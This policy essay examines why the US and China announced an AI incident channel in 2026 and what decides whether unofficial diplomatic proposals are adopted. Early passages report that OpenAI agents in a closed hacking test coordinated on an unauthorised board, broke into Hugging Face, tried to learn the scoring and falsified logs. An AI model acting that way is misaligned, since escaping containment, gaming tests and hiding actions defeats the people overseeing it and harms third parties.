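Alarm over Claude Mythos better explains the May agreement. Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected users. Elmgren and Koh think its release changed the Trump administration's attitude to advanced AI, and they found that it worried Chinese experts as well. On 13 May, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. Criminals could use such a model against either country, which would also explain why Bessent first talked about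 keeping these systems from non-state actors.

Between May and September, however, he moved from stopping the spread of models to reporting incidents. During those months, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills from 11 to 13 July in what was supposed to be a closed environment. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to VOA, Reuters reported that they also falsified logs to hide their actions.

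The attack showed that a well-known company could lose control of its own agents, a failure that rules against criminals would not prevent. In September, Xiao cited it as evidence that the two countries needed to communicate, and added that defenders had contained the agents partly with an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. She had already asked for an incident mechanism in May, and the attack strengthened her case.

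It also came too late to explain why talks were happening. On 21 July Reuters reported that Bessent would lead talks in September, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents only the day before, according to its technical report. Officials were probably already planning the September talks, and the attack may have changed what they wanted from the meeting.

The IAPS design appeared in the same months and could have had a similar effect. Some features of the official version suggest that the Treasury didn't simply copy it. Elmgren and Koh set a threshold of danger to life or property and suggested the State Department as a possible American lead, whereas Bessent proposed a national security threshold and took charge of the dialogue himself. Godek and Elmgren's plan looks closer on the question of who leads, because they wanted appointed representatives to do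 so, as in the former Strategic and Economic Dialogue, where the treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier had led the economic talks. But officials in both capitals remembered that dialogue and could have used it as a model without a think tank's suggestion.

Godek and Elmgren also had little time to influence the September agreement. They wrote that officials would meet on AI "this month", which probably means September, since they were still recommending that the governments establish a dialogue. If so, they published at most three weeks before Bessent announced one.

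An official's account of how the Treasury prepared its proposal would be much better evidence than these comparisons. Bessent's public explanation was that the world's two leading AI powers ought to be more transparent with each other, according to United Daily News' *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」*. That explanation is equally consistent with a proposal prompted by a think-tank paper, a frightening incident or simple prudence.

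On 28 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the agreement was closer to American thinking, given that China had long preferred broad rules made through the United Nations. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should be the main forum but said China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*. He did not claim the channel as a Chinese proposal. But Xiao and Cai had both recommended something similar before Washington did, so Chinese officials who wanted to accept the American plan could find support for it at home.

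Some commentators in China argued instead that Washington wanted a summit on AI because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). That fear might explain why the United States wanted to talk, but a notification channel would do very little to slow Chinese companies.

Most likely, Mythos helped restart the talks, the Hugging Face attack turned attention towards incidents, and both presidents wanted a result that required little of them. The scholars had made an incident channel a familiar idea, but they probably contributed less to the September agreement than Mythos and the attack did. The governments still have to write definitions and procedures, and a detailed draft could save them a lot of work.

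### Unanswered calls

Sceptics can point to a poor record of crisis calls between the two countries. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, China did not answer Washington's calls on the leaders' hotline. The same happened in 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. Elmgren and Koh add that China left the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States.

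The defence link would also be too slow for many AI incidents, because each side must give 48 hours' notice before a call. If Washington had requested a call when the agent entered the port's software, the two sides would have spoken 42 hours after the engineer shut the agent down.

In all four cases Chinese leaders were angry with the United States, and refusing to talk was one way to show it. They might well be angry again if an American agent broke into a Chinese port, and could again refuse to talk. Unlike a telephone call, a written notice can be useful even if nobody answers it, as long as the right person reads it. Beijing could pass the facts to the port's defenders without replying. This is a good reason to base the channel on written messages between working-level staff. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should reach the two leaders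 quickly, and for that they would still need to talk.

Elmgren and Koh's regular exchanges are meant to prevent another kind of failure, in which nobody at the other end knows what to do. They may also make it easier to notice when a government stops answering and to see that it has chosen to. That would not prevent a boycott, but it might give officials an early sign that the line was no longer dependable.

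The Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao is more hopeful. In The Straits Times' report on the alert system, he says the two countries need only admit that both are vulnerable, and don't have to trust each other first. That is true of setting up the channel, but each side still has to believe the other when it reports that an intrusion was accidental. Christopher LaRoche warns in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, which EconoTimes summarises, that without a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

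### Bargaining over the channel

A government could threaten to suspend the channel to get something else. Elmgren and Koh expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has over earlier mechanisms. They think the best protection is for both sides to fear AI accidents about equally, since neither would then be doing the other a favour by taking part. They see signs of this in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

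Putting the dialogue under the trade consultations makes this problem worse. Bessent and He also bargain over tariffs, farm goods and minerals, and their governments' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue would also be negotiating over the damage.

Xiao wants governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Granting even this modest request would let the timing of AI talks affect American export policy. On 16 November, with the next session due that month, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. China threatened countermeasures. Three days later Trump and Xi met anyway and promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

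That is mildly encouraging, as is US trade representative Jamieson Greer's statement that the September discussion of AI did not touch on export controls. At the official talks in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation soon raised them. Using the trade teams also has some advantages. They had held eight rounds of talks by September, according to National Business Daily (2026). They know each other and can reach their presidents quickly. The staff who send and receive notices could still work in other agencies, so that a trade dispute would not affect them directly.

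Neither government expects the dialogue to end the competition. The day after the Shenzhen visit, Trump said the two countries could establish safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. A voluntary channel fits within that limit because it restricts no company and reveals nothing until someone sends a message.

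### What companies have to tell first

If the Hugging Face attack had hit a Chinese platform instead, even a perfect line between the two governments would not have given China a quick warning. The attack began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so the US government would have had nothing to pass on for those nine days. A 15-day limit counted from that discovery would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 4 August to report it.

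Triolo therefore thinks both governments need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents, and then an agreement on which incidents to share with each other. The American state laws do only part of this, since their reports go to state offices and they probably would not have covered the Medicare intrusion. The Straits Times also describes private-sector involvement as missing from the plan. Godek and Elmgren's design would include companies by giving their representatives seats in one of the subgroups.

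Xiao calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". Companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. A contact point in a ministry would need engineers it could reach at any hour, and most of them would work for the companies whose systems had failed.

Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is weak in both countries but do not want to wait for it to improve, because setting up the channel will take time too. That seems right, provided the channel also accepts questions. If Chinese defenders could send Washington the time of an intrusion and the addresses it came from, CAISI could ask the handful of American companies with capable agents to search their logs. The company responsible might then find its runaway agents within hours, even if it had not suspected that any were missing.

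## What decides whether an unofficial scheme is adopted

Researchers in China and the United States proposed an AI incident channel in mid-2026, and their governments announced one that September. Biologists held trial inspections of laboratories in the 1960s, but the biological weapons treaty still doesn't provide for inspections. Design quality can't explain the difference, because the biologists had tested their scheme and no test of the channel has become public.

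The table compares the eight cases. "Matching interests" means the interests of rival states in the international cases, and those of regulators and companies in the domestic ones.

| Case | Forum | Access to officials | Technical trial | Triggering event | Matching interests | Institution ready to run it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic monitoring | Pugwash; NRDC; an official expert group | Good in Moscow, weaker in Washington | Yes, from 1984 | End of the Cold War | Only in the 1990s | Yes, after the trials | Treaty of 1996, not in force; stations running |
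| Hotlines and accident notices | Private advocates; senators' working group; IAEA experts | Good | None known | Cuba and Chernobyl; none just before the message centres | Strong | Foreign and defence ministries | Adopted; message centres in daily use |
| Chemicals, biology, plutonium | Pugwash; SIPRI | Good | Yes, in plants and laboratories | Chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war; none for biology | Strong on chemicals, weak on biology | Regulators already in chemical plants | Binding for chemicals, voluntary for the rest |
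| AI incident reports | Volunteer databases; OECD expert group | Good at the OECD | The databases themselves | None clear | Partial | New offices in Europe, an existing one in California | Some duties in force, others pending |
| Training-run reports | Research groups; RAND | Very good | No | New models of 2023 | Partial | Commerce Department, short of resources; EU AI Office | American duty revoked, European duty in force |
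| Compute declarations between states | American and British research groups | Some in Washington, none known in Beijing | No | None yet | Weak | No | Not adopted |
| US–China AI dialogues | Brookings–Tsinghua; Thailand group; IDAIS | Good in Washington, uncertain in Beijing | War games | None | Strong on nuclear control, weak on runaway AI | No | Perhaps some help with the 2024 Lima statement |
| US–China incident channel | IAPS; Tsinghua and Fudan scholars | Unclear | No | Mythos; Hugging Face attack | Fairly strong on accidents | No staff named | Announced, with no published procedures |

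### How ideas reach officials

In *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015), Peter Jones writes that officials tend to distrust ideas from outside the bureaucracy, partly because they fear losing control of an issue. Organisers of unofficial talks therefore invite people whom officials already know, often retired colleagues, who take the ideas back to them. Some people who worked on the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had earlier taken part in unofficial talks on the subject. Jones doubts that those talks caused the deal, but is sure they made the negotiators more familiar with each other's concerns.

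If Jones is right, schemes should be adopted most often where people move between unofficial and official settings. The OECD's incident work fits this pattern, because people from the AI Incident Database helped to write it. So do the chemical weapons talks, whose negotiators attended the Pugwash workshops. Compute declarations fit less well. Staff at RAND, which had advised the White House, co-wrote a detailed study of how to verify them, but no government has taken it up.

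Jones also describes an "Autonomy Dilemma", in which participants close to government can get their ideas heard but tend to think like officials, while independent participants think more freely but have trouble getting heard. MIRI wrote a complete treaty that no government wants to lead. The Brookings–Tsinghua group, whose American team is led by a former Pentagon policy chief, reached a modest consensus on nuclear weapons that both presidents could endorse.

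Ronald Fisher (2020), in *Transfer Effects from Problem‐Solving Workshops to Negotiations*, divides transfer into eight successive components, so a successful workshop is only part of the process. He concedes that we will probably never know exactly what transfer contributes to a peace process. That seems right for political decisions but too pessimistic for technical details. Historians can follow the Finnish reports on chemical samples into the Geneva negotiations, but no public record shows why Xi accepted human control over nuclear weapons.

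Fisher's model also comes from a different kind of work. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, uses Fisher's earlier definition of the method as "small group, problem-solving discussions between unofficial representatives of identity groups or states". A researcher who suggests a compute threshold represents neither an identity group nor a state, and has to persuade only one government.

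In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas described networks of experts that he called "epistemic communities". Their members are professionals with recognised knowledge of a subject who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Leaders facing a technical problem they do not understand turn to these experts. If experts in several countries give the same advice, their governments' policies should become more alike. Guest and colleagues think such networks helped with nuclear arms control.

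The Group of Scientific Experts, which spent years working out how to exchange seismic data, fits Haas's account well. The seismologists of 1959 are a problem for it, because they had the same data and still divided by nationality. Haas could answer that they were not yet a community, because they disagreed about which readings to discard. The biological case is harder to explain, because scientists from several countries agreed on trial inspections and their governments then wrote a treaty without any. Expert agreement seems to affect the content of a treaty more than the decision to have one.

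In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described how subjects get onto the agenda in Washington. He identified three fairly independent streams: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists keep ready, and politics, including elections and changes in the public mood. A "policy window" opens when the three come together, and it may close quickly.

Chernobyl fits Kingdon's theory, since the accident-notification guidelines were already in print. So do the nuclear risk reduction centres, because the senators' plan had to wait for the politics to change. The theory's weakness is that one can always say afterwards that the politics were not ready. A prediction about the US–China AI channel would be a fairer test, because there has been a recent scare, several drafts exist and both presidents are willing. If Kingdon is right, officials are likely either to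 write the channel's procedures soon or to lose the chance, perhaps when the trade truce runs out in January 2027.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and has funded several US–China dialogues, borrows another idea from research on lobbying. Lobbyists often do research and drafting for politicians who already agree with them, and the charity's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* calls the foreign-policy equivalent a "diplomatic subsidy". This describes many of the cases fairly well. The chemical negotiators already wanted a treaty when the Finnish reports reached them, and the OECD was already working on AI incidents when the database's editors joined in. It does not describe outsiders who change a government's mind. The best-known such claim concerns missile defence.

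### Soviet scientists and missile defence

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles to shoot down nuclear missiles. Some American scientists thought these defences would make war more likely. The cheapest response to a rival's defences is to build enough warheads to overwhelm them, which speeds up the arms race. Defences also work better against a weakened retaliation than against a full attack, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to strike first. This reasoning was unfamiliar in Moscow, where the military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent.

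American scientists argued for limits on missile defences at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of it. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* traces the results. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation appears to have been deeply sceptical. Later that year, after more informal meetings, he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who knew him thought the meetings had changed his mind. In 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

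There is decent evidence that the meetings persuaded at least one important Soviet scientist, but it is harder to show that the scientists persuaded their leaders. They had the connections to do so, and an argument between a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official at a 1967 conference came to the leadership's attention. But hardly any record survives of what the scientists told Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues. Soviet leaders later gave the same reasons for limiting defences as the American scientists had, but they had also heard those reasons from American officials and may have repeated them to make negotiations easier.

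If the Soviet leaders still believed that missile defence could work, they gave up something they valued by signing the treaty, and the scientists' argument helps to explain why they did. If their own engineers had convinced them that it would never stop a serious attack, they lost little by signing and gained better relations with Washington. Evangelista thinks some optimism about the technology survived, but the available evidence doesn't settle the question.

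Even on his account, American scientists had worked out the idea before they took it to Pugwash. The meetings added Soviet advocates, who probably made the treaty somewhat more likely at a time when Brezhnev wanted an arms agreement anyway.

According to Founders Pledge, Evangelista also argues that the concentration of power in Moscow helped the scientists, because anyone who persuaded the general secretary could get past opponents in the military and the arms industry. The same might be true in Xi's China, although Founders Pledge is very uncertain how far the comparison holds.

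### The trouble with studying successes

People study Pugwash's work on missile defence partly because a treaty followed. Abandoned schemes are harder to find, because organisers seldom publish a history of a dialogue that achieved nothing. Suppose that ten adopted schemes and ninety abandoned ones all had a former official among their authors. Someone who saw only the adopted schemes could wrongly conclude that having a former official led to adoption. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2023) avoids part of this problem by examining obstacles to transfer in Yemen and Syria as well as effective cases.

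Founders Pledge cites Tobias Böhmelt's estimate, based on data from many conflicts, that official mediation is about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompany it, but treats the figure as weak evidence because of selection effects. For example, organisers may find it easier to start talks where the two sides are already inclined to agree.

A donor may still have a good reason to study the greatest successes. According to Founders Pledge, a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, so fifty dialogues of ten sessions each would cost $50 million to $150 million. That would be cheap if one of the fifty prevented a war, even if the other 49 produced only glossaries. But the donor cannot learn from studying that one success whether to expect such a result once in fifty attempts or once in five thousand.

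The eight cases in the table have the same bias. In seven of them, governments eventually announced or adopted something related to the unofficial work, which must be far above the usual rate for think-tank proposals.

### What former negotiators expect

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, compared how two groups rated twelve possible topics for official talks. The groups were seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track 2 talks on AI safety. Each person gave each topic two ratings from 1 to 5, one for feasibility, meaning the chance that the talks would make meaningful progress, and one for value, meaning how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

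Both groups generally thought the topics valuable. The former officials rated only two above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the leading topics were nuclear risk, AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors.

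Thirteen people are too few to establish much. If one of the seven officials had rated a topic 4 instead of 2, that group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel found the officials through professional contacts and the others through contacts and referrals, so each group may share atypical opinions. All the officials were American and out of office. Their choice of nuclear risk may also be a poor guide to what is possible next, since the two governments had already agreed on a principle in that area in 2024.

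The gap between the groups is still believable, because former negotiators have watched agreements fail and dialogue organisers have some reason to think that dialogues work. The negotiators could be wrong, though, if fear of AI accidents has made Beijing more willing to cooperate than it was in their talks.

### Cases that lack a condition

Access to officials is close to necessary, because someone has to bring a scheme to a person who can adopt it. The OECD drew on one volunteer database, the AI Incident Database, for its reporting form, but not on another, AIAAIC. Some of the AI Incident Database's people sat on the OECD's expert group, but the database also recorded more detail than AIAAIC, so access may not be the whole explanation. Access is not enough either. SIPRI told British ministers about the laboratory inspections before Britain proposed the biological weapons treaty, but the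 inspections were not adopted.

Governments have often adopted schemes without a technical trial. Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report on training runs, though nobody had practised making such reports, and the 1963 US-Soviet hotline used ordinary teletype equipment. Trials matter more when a government must rely on a scheme to catch a rival cheating. The test-ban negotiators had a working seismic network to copy, but negotiators of compute declarations today would have nothing comparable.

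A triggering event mostly affects when a scheme is adopted. Chernobyl sped up the nuclear accident convention, but the EU set its deadlines for reporting AI incidents without any disaster.

Matching interests come closest to explaining which rivals reached an agreement. Domestic cases are different because a legislature can impose a duty on unwilling companies, as California did, while nobody can impose one on China or the United States.

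A government's actions elsewhere are better evidence of its interests than an agreement it has joined, because it is circular to conclude from an agreement that the interests must have matched. Kimmel points out that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and expects it to see proposals for an AI deal as a covert way to contain it. If so, compute declarations will remain unattractive to Beijing for as long as it has fewer chips, even if engineers solve the technical problems.

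Governments can also announce a scheme without an institution to run it, as they did with the AI incident channel. Of the conditions in the table, having such an institution matters least for adoption, though perhaps most for what happens afterwards.

### From adoption to use

Xiao Qian's "expertise-authority gap" is between companies and governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds a similar gap within each government. In Washington, CAISI knows most about testing advanced models but cannot control their release. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks. China's AI safety institute is a network of organisations, and several of its members test models, but the institute itself does not. An incident notice might therefore reach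 an official who cannot judge it, or an engineer who cannot order anyone to respond.

According to Asia Society, the official channel opened in Geneva in 2024 did not outlast the Biden administration, mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it. The change of president seems at least as good an explanation. Training-run reporting to the Commerce Department ended at the same time, even though the department is a permanent agency with technical staff. Only an executive order had required those reports.

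An agreement also needs terms that each side can check. In 2015 Xi and Obama each promised that their country would not conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping its own companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither country trusted the other to judge intent. An incident channel that excluded "hostile" acts could have the same problem.

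Even a well-staffed hotline works only when both sides are willing to use it. In 2020, according to a former American policymaker interviewed by Founders Pledge, Chinese officials feared an American attack in the South China Sea. They first raised this in Track 2 and Track 1.5 talks, and word reached Pentagon leaders, who used the Defense Telephone Link to tell their counterparts that no attack was coming. The same link was available during the 2023 balloon incident, but Chinese officials were angry and did not want reassurance.

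Routine messages, like those between the nuclear message centres, help with the more ordinary failures. Unlike goodwill, they are something negotiators can write into an agreement.

### What unofficial work costs

Jones acknowledges that the same small elite often dominates Track 2 and that its members can think too much alike. The Charney Resolution Center reports a related criticism of peace talks, that focusing on elites leaves out important voices and produces agreements that do not represent the wider society. Cai Cuihong's demand that developing countries take part in AI governance applies to most of the forums in the table. Jones argues in response to such concerns that the participants should suit the purpose. That works for an accident message, which a few well-connected people can design without harming anyone else, but it is less convincing for a rule on who may train advanced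 AI, which would affect every country that hopes to build its own.

Political balance also matters. Founders Pledge thinks some dialogues lean slightly to the left and recommends inviting conservatives so that the work can continue whichever American party is in power. It also points out that officials who lose their jobs after an election can join the unofficial talks and continue to use their knowledge there.

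Donors influence the work even when they attach no conditions. Jones says a trustworthy convener refuses conditional money and discloses who is paying. Founders Pledge suggests using several donors, ideally from neutral countries. These are sensible protections against a donor who wants a particular conclusion, but donors can still choose the topic. Founders Pledge advises donors who worry about extreme risks to fund dialogues specifically on those risks. It helped pay for the Brookings dialogue and the one that met in Thailand. A donor who cared more about biased welfare decisions would have paid for different meetings.

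Companies have a similar influence through their expertise and through papers their staff help write, such as *Frontier AI Regulation*. Defenders can fairly reply that regulators need that expertise and that open authorship is better than private lobbying. But outsiders without the companies' data will struggle to tell which details of a proposal serve the public and which serve the companies.

Governments can exploit the talks too. The KGB and the East German Stasi put money and agents into Western peace movements, and a Reagan official called Pugwash figures "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Founders Pledge recommends that organisers debrief participants, ask for evidence behind surprising claims and compare what they hear in different dialogues. It admits that organisers currently make few such comparisons.

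A more common worry is that talks take the place of action. Kimmel notes that both governments may want talks without action, because talks can fill out a summit statement, make them look responsible or delay binding rules. Unofficial talks can serve the same purposes, since a minister can point to them when someone asks what the government is doing. Supporters answer that unofficial talks cost little and keep a connection open when official talks stop, as in 2020. That is a good answer to complaints about money, but it doesn't address delay, which organisers could reduce by setting a date for a draft or a trial and publishing whether they met it.

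Finally, outsiders may design a scheme that the people who have to run it cannot use. According to the publisher's description of *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, many practitioners do not know the realities and pressures of official work. Outsiders can avoid this problem by consulting the operators early. Pugwash took its ideas to chemical plants, where managers could object before diplomats had fixed the rules.

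After the May summit, Washington asked for public comments on a planned US–China Board of Trade, and Kimmel proposes that it do the same for the AI talks. Companies and researchers could say which safety measures would be less effective without the other government's participation and which practices industry would support. An American request would probably draw few responses from the Chinese officials and engineers at the other end of the channel, so Beijing would have to ask them itself.
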